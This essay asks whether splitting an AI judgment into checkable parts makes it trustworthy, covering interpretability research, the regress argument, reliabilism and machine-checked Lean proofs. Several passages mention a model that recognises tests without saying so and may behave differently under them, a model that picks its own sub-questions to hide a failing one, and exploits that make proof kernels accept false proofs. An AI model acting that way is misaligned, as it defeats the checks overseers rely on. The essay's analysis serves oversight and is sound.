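# Does splitting an AI's judgment into smaller judgments make it more trustworthy?

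## What it means to split a judgment into parts

People who build and audit AI systems rely on AI models to judge things such as whether a proof is correct, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether another model's answer deserves a good grade. Several methods in AI safety replace one such judgment with smaller ones that people or simple programs can examine one at a time. The hope is that someone who cannot tell whether the large answer is right can still tell whether the small ones are. The standing objection, called the regress argument, is that each small answer still comes from a model nobody can inspect, so the same problem applies to the small answers.

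### Why people call these models opaque

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a stored weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is one more stored number and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are inputs to the next. A large language model, which reads and writes text, can have billions or even trillions of stored numbers. A training program sets these numbers by starting from random values, comparing the network's output with the desired output on many examples, and adjusting each number in the direction that reduces the error. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in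 Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Anyone with a network's weights can print them all and replay every multiplication, but that doesn't give them an explanation a person could use. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone knows its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. They also give examples of how different a network's method can be from the one a person would guess. A small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2) used a Fourier transform, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. Image models have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

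An *opaque model* is one whose outputs anyone can observe but whose internal computation nobody can currently follow well enough to say why it gave them. A model could stop being opaque if people learn to follow its computation.

### How far inspection reaches in December 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. An early problem was that many single neurons looked "polysemantic", meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. A famous one in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to train a second model to separate the concepts before they could study them, and much of the field did that.

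The large laboratories have since set less ambitious goals for interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, but this has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people may learn less from reading their text.

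The tools that have improved most are those that translate a network's internal state into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, made from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into an English description, the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the tool to find cases where the model had represented a situation as a test but had not said so. However, training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and the translator is itself a large language model, so the reader has to trust a second opaque model to report on the first. According to Lindsey, Anthropic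 already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A more hopeful camp also grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its founding examples. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's group at the startup Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages change with the threshold for what counts as "one thing".

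Some support has come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

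Other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

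Cammarata's ninety per cent and Hilton's hundredth of one per cent probably measure different things. Cammarata counted neurons that somebody can label sensibly, while Hilton was talking about how the whole model works. Labelling every neuron would still not explain how thousands of them combined to produce a particular answer, and Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets even one fact wrong. For now, inspectors can often say what a neuron responds to and can sometimes detect something that a model left out of its text. But they cannot take an arbitrary "yes" from a large model and explain why it was not a "no", which is enough to raise the objection.

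### One judgment, split three ways

Suppose a ministry of education receives a research report whose main claim is that free school meals raised attendance by 8%. An official asks a model whether the report supports that claim, and the model answers "yes". The official has to decide whether to accept the answer with no other information.

The official asks three questions instead. Are the sources the report cites real? Do the figures in the report match those in the sources? Does the conclusion follow from the figures? If all three answers are "yes", the main claim counts as supported.

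A *decomposition* like this one replaces a single judgment with several smaller ones and a rule for combining their answers. Each of the three questions is a *sub-judgment*. The *combination rule* here is "all three must be yes", but it could also be a majority vote or a weighted sum. An *intermediate value* is whatever one part passes to the next. For example, the part that looks for the sources passes a list of the ones it found to the part that compares figures, and each part passes a "yes" or "no" to the combination rule.

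A *checker* is any person or tool that tests a sub-judgment, and the three questions suit different checkers. A short program can look up each source in a library catalogue. An official can open the cited tables and compare the numbers in about an hour. It is harder to check whether the conclusion follows, since attendance might have risen for some other reason, so the official may have to ask a statistician or a second model, which is cheaper.

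The *trusted base* is everything the official must rely on without further checking in order to rely on the conclusion. Before the split, it was in effect the model. After the split, the official no longer relies on the model for whether the sources exist, because the catalogue settles that regardless of the model's answer. The trusted base now includes the catalogue, the lookup program and the combination rule, plus a second model if one confirms the last step. It also includes the easily overlooked assumption that these three questions together amount to the original one.

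### Accuracy, a better view, and assurance

People who recommend splitting a judgment may have any of three benefits in mind. The split may make the answer right more often, it may let the official see how the answer arose, or it may supply *assurance*, which means evidence that justifies relying on a judgment. A judgment can be accurate without such evidence. Arguments about splitting go wrong when each side has a different benefit in mind.

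Splitting a judgment can make it more accurate without giving the person who relies on it any new reason to believe it. Suppose the three questions lead the model to attend to the sources, so that it judges 90 reports in 100 correctly instead of 80, but the software still shows the official only the final "yes". Testing the model on reports whose quality is already known would give the official a real reason to rely on it, at least for similar reports. But that reason would come from the test, which would have worked just as well on the unsplit model.

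Splitting a judgment can also make it easier to inspect without making it more accurate. Suppose the official sees all three answers: the sources are real, the figures match, and the conclusion does not follow. Because a fixed rule computed the verdict from those answers, the official knows which one made the report fail. But that answer may be wrong, since the model may be just as bad at judging inferences as it was at judging whole reports. It may also have written "figures match" without comparing any figures.

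It is common to gain assurance without the other two. Suppose the model was already right about the sources every time, and the ministry adds the catalogue lookup, which returns only "passed" or "failed". Accuracy doesn't change, and the official learns nothing about how the model reached its answer. But the official now has a reason to believe that the sources exist, one that would hold even if the model's answers were guesses.

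### Where a split judgment can fail

There are four places to look when a split judgment comes out wrong.

- A part is wrong. The model accepts a source because the journal exists, although the journal never printed the article.
- An intermediate value means something other than its label. The second part hands on a score called "figures match", and the score in fact tracks how professional the tables look. On most reports nobody would notice, since careful authors tend to produce both tidy tables and correct ones. The image models that found fish by looking for fingers had the same fault.
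- The combination rule is wrong. "All three must be yes" throws out a sound report over one invented source in a footnote that has no bearing on the main claim. A majority vote makes the opposite mistake and passes a report with real sources, accurate figures and a conclusion that does not follow from them.
- The split omits something that matters. The sources are real, the figures match, the conclusion follows, and the report's author has left out four larger studies that found no effect on attendance. None of the three questions asks about missing studies.

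An omission is the hardest of these to catch by checking the parts. Better checkers will never find the missing studies, because the answers to all three parts are correct.

### What many parts do to the odds

Even when the split is a good one, the number of parts matters. Suppose the ministry uses 20 questions, each answer is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one question makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 20 answers are right is then

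0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. With three questions it would be about 86%. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, each answer would have to be right about 99.7% of the time, which allows roughly one error in 390.

The effect on the verdict depends on the combination rule. Under "all must be yes", a report that is sound on all 20 points passes only 36% of the time, since a single mistaken "no" stops it. A report with exactly one flaw passes only if the model misses that flaw and gets the other 19 answers right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2%. A single unsplit judgment with 95% accuracy on both sound and flawed reports would have passed 5% of the flawed ones. So the 20 questions protect the ministry somewhat better against bad reports, but they also lead it to reject nearly two thirds of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake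 does.

This depends on *sensitivity*, which is how few wrong sub-judgments are enough to make the combined answer wrong. For the sound report above, one is enough. Asking each question several times and taking a vote can reduce the error in each part. The assumption that errors are independent is shakier, since one model answering all 20 questions may well make the same kind of mistake in many of them.

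### Seven ways of splitting

Researchers have split judgments in quite different ways. In machine-checked proof, a model writes a mathematical argument in a formal language and a small program checks every line. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses those scores to classify the input. Factored cognition divides a large question into small ones that separate people or models answer, each seeing only a small part of the whole.

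In debate, two models argue for opposing answers until their disagreement narrows to one point, which a judge decides. Process supervision grades each step of a model's reasoning during training, instead of only the final answer, as is usual. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the text a model writes while working towards an answer and looks for signs of trouble. In rubric grading, a model marks a piece of work against separate criteria, and a formula combines the marks into a grade.

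## The regress argument, premise by premise

The regress argument has five premises. In all of them, a judgment is "untrusted" when nobody has assurance for it, even if it is correct.

1. The whole judgment is untrusted because an opaque model made it.
2. An opaque model also makes each sub-judgment.
3. Whatever makes the whole untrusted makes each part untrusted.
4. Untrusted parts cannot make a trusted whole.
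5. Splitting the parts again only produces more sub-judgments from an opaque model.

If the first four premises are true, the ministry official gained nothing by splitting one question about school meals into three. If the fifth is also true, splitting it into three hundred would not have helped either. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks splitting can help has to say which premise is false.

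### Does opacity rule out trust?

The best support for premise 1 comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if they do not then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. The opacity is "essential" if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all these elements. Humphreys thought that most of computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

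Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, treated the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and check every step. They drew the sceptical consequence that nobody would be entitled to believe the result of a large simulation if people had to check every step first. A language model looks even worse, because programmers at least wrote the simulation's equations, while nobody wrote down a method for deciding whether a report supports its claim.

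Durán and Formanek reject the requirement to check every step. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's example, an espresso machine that reliably makes good coffee will probably make the next cup good too, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works. In Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for that: checks of the program against its mathematics and against the world, agreement between differently built models, the techniques' history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory to machine learning and deep neural networks.

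On this view, premise 1 is too strong. People can't read an opaque model's reasoning, but they can still gain assurance in other ways, such as by testing the model on reports of known quality.

Critics have found several gaps in the theory. Humphreys, for example, later argued that a rare error can be grave enough to make people stop relying on an algorithm, even if it barely changes the success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a face-matching program that nearly always finds the right suspect and then identifies an innocent person. Durán proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, bad luck is unlikely to explain it, and some of the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. A good record on bare faces, for instance, became inadequate once people put on surgical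 masks. This is sensible advice, but much of it is about repairing trust after an error, and the ministry would like to know beforehand which reports are unlike the ones it tested.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that Durán and Formanek looked for reliability in the computer alone. A rescue robot's screen might show "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits stays cautious, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt also point out that the theory sets no threshold for "reliable", which they think should depend on the moral stakes. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, adds that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, which makes it harder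 to justify trust entirely from the outside.

The theory has a regress of its own. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of residential segregation that starts from random arrangements of people. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, so trust in the simulation depends on trust in the generator, and so on down a chain. Traditional reliabilists stop the chain by denying that anyone needs to know the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to give reasons for relying on a method of verification, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

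Even if computational reliabilism survives these objections, it does not by itself favour splitting, since a good track record would support the unsplit model just as well. Defenders of splitting have to show that there can be evidence for the reliability of the parts that is not available for the whole.

### Who makes a part, and who can check it

Premise 2, that an opaque model also makes each sub-judgment, is often true. The cheapest way to answer twenty small questions is to send them all to the same model, and a developer who wants the answers checked may well send them to another model. Even when a program looks up the sources in a catalogue, a model may have chosen the titles.

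Premise 2 concerns who makes the answer, but assurance depends on who can check it. In a machine-checked proof, it doesn't matter how the model came up with a line if the checking program accepts it. The same is true of a source that the official finds on the library's shelf. Premise 2 can therefore be true without undermining assurance in the way the argument requires.

The argument against splitting has to rest on premise 3, the premise that the parts inherit whatever was wrong with the whole. There is a good case for this premise, because a model may use the same billions of stored numbers to compare two percentages as to judge an entire report, and nobody can follow either computation. If the model favours professional-looking work, that preference may affect its answer to "do the figures match?" as much as its verdict on the report.

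This case shows that the smaller judgments are opaque too. But the official also distrusted the original "yes" because there was no other practical way to find out whether it was right. That need not be true of the smaller judgments. An official who cannot redo a study of school attendance can open two tables and see whether both contain the number 8.

Opacity in Humphreys's sense allows for this difference because it is relative to a person. One mathematician may need a step in a proof spelled out that another finds too trivial to mention. Durán and Formanek make a similar point about a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who already knows how it works may take its output as given. Someone who knew all the hardware that well could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but wouldn't have time to do the same for a much larger program.

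Small parts can also build up a track record faster. Suppose the ministry has 30 old reports whose quality experts have settled, and the model judges all 30 correctly. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a model that gets one report in fifty wrong would manage the same more than half the time:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Now suppose each report contains 100 figures that a clerk can compare with the sources. This gives 3,000 comparisons with known answers. A model that got even one comparison in a thousand wrong would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score, if its errors were independent:

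0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the ministry can learn far more about how well the model compares figures than about how well it judges whole reports. But a model that recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, may behave differently in it, which would make a record of test results less useful. The clerk also has no similar supply of known answers about whether a report's conclusion follows from its figures. Splitting may therefore leave all the difficulty in the one part that nobody can check, and the regress argument would be right about that part.

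### Can untrusted parts make a trusted whole?

Premise 4 looks obvious when the combination rule is "all must be yes", because the probability that every part is right can't be higher than the probability that the weakest part is right. If the official has no evidence about one part, it is hard to see how they could have evidence for the verdict.

Other rules are more forgiving. Suppose three checkers answer the same question, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two of them are right is

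0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

or about 97%. An official who needs 95% could not rely on any one of these checkers but could rely on their vote. Engineers and juries make use of the same fact.

The weak point is the assumption that the checkers' errors are independent. Suppose half of each checker's errors come from a fault that all three share, so they are all wrong together 5% of the time. The majority vote is then right only about 94% of the time, and adding more checkers with the same fault could not raise that above 95%. Three copies of one model may share about half their errors, or more.

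Durán and Formanek's second source of evidence, agreement between differently built models, relies on this kind of variety. They describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second put the share of people affected 5–10% higher because it left out much of the detail about contacts. The agreement on timing is much stronger evidence than a second run of either model would have been, because the two models worked out the timing in different ways.

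So premise 4 is false as a general rule, but a weaker version is true. The official can't trust the vote without any evidence about the parts. Somebody needs evidence that the voters are right more often than not and that they don't all fail together.

### The little man inside the little man

Philosophers of mind have dealt with an argument much like premise 5. Suppose somebody explains sight by saying that a little man in the head, a *homunculus*, looks at a picture of what the eyes take in. They must then explain how the little man sees, which seems to require another little man inside him. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* compares the result to a set of Russian dolls. Replacing the little man with a committee wouldn't help if each member could do everything he could. The best defence of premise 5 is that, in the same way, a crowd of opaque judges is no easier to understand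 than one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered in *Brainstorms* (1978) that a committee does help if its members are less clever than the person they explain. Each member is in turn a committee of still less clever members. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he recalls that the process stops at members who need only enough intelligence "to pick the larger of two numbers", a job a machine can do. William Lycan defended a similar view and described a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented". In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor breaks the position into three conditions. The parts must have different abilities from the whole, these abilities must be simpler, and the process must continue until nothing mental is left.

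Prony ran a real organisation much like this during the French Revolution, dividing the calculation of huge mathematical tables among many human computers. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, each computer needed to understand only one step, while a master mathematician could survey the whole process. Charles Babbage later used Prony's system as a model for his calculating engine.

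A language model that answers all of its own sub-questions does not meet Dennett's conditions, because simplifying the questions does not make the model answering them any simpler. It is as if Prony had put the same brilliant, secretive mathematician at every desk, who might add two numbers when asked, or might work out what the table was for and write down whatever suited him. A model asked only whether two figures match may still recognise the report they came from.

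The regress can still end if the small task no longer needs the large model. A one-line program can decide whether 8.0 equals 8, or check the model's answer. So the test for each part is whether something simpler could do it. A simple program could check whether a source exists, but not whether a conclusion follows. Splitting the latter question into "is there another explanation?" and "is that explanation plausible?" may leave the official with two questions as hard as the original, and in such cases premise 5 is true.

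However, not every part has to be stupid. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, pointed out that clever homunculi can explain particular events. If surgeons found a little man in somebody's head looking at the images from the eyes, that would explain why the person can see a page, but not what seeing is. Similarly, when a clever model answers all three questions, the official learns why this report failed, but not what makes the model's answers right or wrong in general.

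Figdor goes further and argues that parts may share an ability with the whole. Planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and nobody finds this mysterious. One reason is that physicists have equations for determining whether a thing is rotating, whatever its size. Figdor is writing about how to explain minds, but the point applies quite well to deciding when to rely on a machine. A clever part is acceptable if there is a standard, independent of that part, for telling whether it did its job. Dennett's simple machines are one way to get such a standard, and a statistician who can recognise a bad inference is another.

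Dennett still thinks the original answer is basically right, but now believes it stopped the regress at least one step too early, because neurons compete for energy and influence instead of working in the orderly way that the word "committee" suggests. So a part that seems too simple to cause trouble might still cause it.

### When the parts are fine and the whole is not

Even when everybody trusts the parts, the whole may be untrustworthy. Prony's tables had a mathematician who could survey the entire process, but most divided work has nobody in that position. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the number of people who contribute to a day-labourer's ordinary comforts "exceeds all computation". Each of them may understand their own job well, even if none of them can survey the whole.

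John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has applied this worry to AI. He understands transistors, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it. He still doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network. So a system can be uninterpretable even when somebody understands its pieces and how they were put together. Humphreys quotes a physicist who similarly argues that someone who could track every molecule in a glass of water would have a huge amount of data and no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it.

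Wentworth thinks the same is true of alignment, which roughly means that a system does what its overseers want. An overseer could watch any single logic gate in a malicious program and see nothing suspicious, but this would do almost nothing to stop the program. Very capable agents may be an exception. If each of them is aligned and can predict how its actions will affect the whole, they might coordinate to keep the whole aligned. People in large organisations can't do this because nobody sees the full picture, and neither could many limited models that each handle one small piece. According to Wentworth, the problem gets worse as the number of pieces grows.

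Ivan Vendrov replied that supporters of splitting would agree with nearly all of this. They believe only that people can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable whole, not that such pieces always form one. Chip factories have billions of components, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. Vendrov sees such examples as evidence that people collectively know how to build huge systems that remain interpretable. On this view, the remaining work is more engineering than research. Vendrov worries instead that equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret might be much easier to build.

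Others in the discussion doubted that people understand such systems well enough to give solid guarantees about them. Philosophers have had much the same dispute about scientific software. Julian Newman argued that well-designed software is not opaque, because dividing it into modules helps people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek answered that good design also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides details from the programmer that still matter at a lower level.

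The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which Durán uses as an example of a grave error, shows how this can go wrong. Its engineers had reused a guidance module that had worked properly on Ariane 4, and nobody had adequately checked that it suited the new rocket. The module stored the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently from Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

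Wentworth and Vendrov disagree less than it first appears, because "not necessarily" is compatible with "sometimes, with effort". But Vendrov's examples may be more favourable than a typical split judgment. Programmers wrote the kernel so that other programmers could read it, they precisely defined what its parts pass to one another, and it is tested every day by running on a vast number of computers. A split judgment has these advantages only if somebody provides them. Its parts often pass English sentences to one another, and Wentworth considers natural language an obviously leaky and lossy way to connect parts. People mostly agree on what "tree" means, but clients regularly fail to tell a seller what they want. If one part reports that "the evidence is broadly consistent", the next may take this to mean more than the first established.

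### Five questions to ask about a split

Whether a particular split provides assurance depends on facts about that split, and five questions bring out most of them.

- **Who or what checks the parts?** A catalogue, a clerk and a second opaque model are very different checkers. If the checker is a model, it needs evidence of its own, such as a record on questions with known answers. The part that only a model can check deserves the closest look, because the difficulty of the original question may have ended up there.
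- **Do the intermediate values mean what they say?** The ministry could make a table untidy without changing its numbers and see whether the "figures match" score falls. A score can also pass on more information than its label suggests, which is called leakage.
- **How sensitive is the combination?** A rule that a single wrong answer can upset, such as "all must be yes", needs more reliable parts than a majority vote does.
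- **Are the errors independent?** If two checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they should be wrong together about 1% of the time. If they turn out to be wrong together 8% of the time, the second adds very little.
- **Who chose the split?** An official who fixes the questions before seeing the report may still forget to ask about missing studies. But a model that chooses its own questions can leave out the one that the report would fail, and then every answer that the official checks will be correct.

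## Proofs that a small program checks line by line

Machine-checked proof is the clearest example of how steps from an opaque model can combine into a trustworthy whole. The model writes its proof in a formal language whose rules determine exactly which steps are valid.

A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking such proofs. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Formal proof used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

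### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, every object has a type. The number 5 has the type "natural number", and a proof has as its type the statement it proves. A proof of "if P then Q", written P → Q, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The *kernel* is the small program that works out the type of a proof and compares it with the statement that the proof is supposed to establish. Here is a three-line example:

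```
theorem toy (P Q R : Prop) (hp : P) (hpq : P → Q) (hqr : Q → R) : R :=
  have hq : Q := hpq hp
  hqr hq
```

The first line introduces three propositions, P, Q and R, and names three assumptions: `hp` is a proof of P, `hpq` is a proof that P implies Q, and `hqr` is a proof that Q implies R. The R just before `:=` is the statement to prove. For example, P might be "n is divisible by 4", Q "n is even" and R "n² is even".

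On the second line, `hpq` takes a proof of P. The kernel finds that `hp` has type P, so the result is a proof of Q, as the line declares. On the third line, `hqr` takes a proof of Q and `hq` is one, so the result is a proof of R. That matches the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the last line were `hqr hp`, the kernel would compare P with Q, find different symbols and reject the proof, even if P, Q and R were all true.

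Real proofs need more rules, such as those for replacing a name with its definition, carrying out a calculation, or proving something about all natural numbers by induction. *Theorem Proving in Lean*, an introduction to the system, explains that every inference needs a justification from earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to the axioms. People and AI models rarely write this out in full. They write shorter instructions, which other parts of Lean expand into the complete proof. Those parts are much larger than the kernel, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof they produce.

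The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began developing an early proof assistant, Automath, in the late 1960s. Researchers now use the term *de Bruijn criterion* for the requirement that a proof assistant produce complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. Someone who distrusts Lean's kernel can therefore write another one to check the same proofs.

### Seventeen million lines about the Riemann hypothesis

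The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. This proof came as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would need 520 days just to read them.

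The community certified the proof in one day. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
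2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

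The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Buzzard had taken a similar precaution with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files.

Two mathematicians published detailed records of their checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files, listing the axioms used, and running every file through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the main results depend. Those results include the generalised hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions. At MIT, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the Mathlib library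 files were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies, so nobody had quietly changed a definition in them.

Both of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks. The checkers are ordinary programs, Rubinstein published the scripts, and many other people ran checks of their own, so the evidence doesn't depend only on Claude's word that the checks passed.

The combination rule here is "every step must be valid", which is as sensitive as a rule can be. Suppose a careful reviewer made only one mistake per million declarations, with independent errors. The chance of judging all of them correctly would be

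(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,484,729 ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. A kernel doesn't make mistakes in this way. It applies the same rules every time, so if its programmers implemented them correctly, it will be right about the last declaration as well as the first. The risk is concentrated in programming errors that might affect many proofs at once.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. A more readable edition runs to about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's group checked the short edition with six kernels in a five-hour run, and all six accepted it. The university's computers did not allow the usual sandbox, which isolates the program being tested, but Sutherland ran the same checks in one and got the same result. The short edition added little assurance that the hypothesis is true, because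 it reworked an argument that several kernels had already accepted. Its main benefit is that mathematicians have a much better chance of studying it.

### What people still have to trust

Readers can accept the result without trusting Claude or Alpöge. They still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, and the computer that runs the kernel, and to trust that the formal statement matches the intended one.

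An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, even one that asserts the Riemann hypothesis, so Rubinstein and Sutherland listed the axioms the proof uses. They found only Lean's three standard ones. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a mathematician choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns treating equivalent objects as equal. Hales also cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some additional axioms. Mathematicians who already accept set theory therefore need to assume little more to accept Lean's logic.

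A faulty chip could make a checker wrongly print "accepted", but the same fault would have to affect many different machines. A fault in software they all share is more plausible. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes an error in how Lean managed memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, somebody could use the error to make the official kernel accept a contradiction. The error did not affect checkers that did not rely on Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run.

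### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. Lean accepted the disproof even though the disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Someone could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

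More worryingly, a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false proof. It checked the place that the official kernel had skipped, but a different bug, which its developers had recently fixed, made it wrongly accept a kind of expression that the proof contained. The two bugs were unrelated, but an author who knows about both can write one proof that exploits them. Multiplying the two checkers' small error rates therefore gives a misleading estimate of the chance that both will accept a false proof when its author wants it to pass.

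Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, questioned the practice of storing proofs for independent checking. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. He preferred a design by Robin Milner in which the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the full proof.

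Two days later, however, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. But nanoda accepted one of the further exploits that Selsam reported before the September release, so independent checkers are useful but fallible. It also seems worth storing proofs written by opaque models, so that people who distrust one checker can run another.

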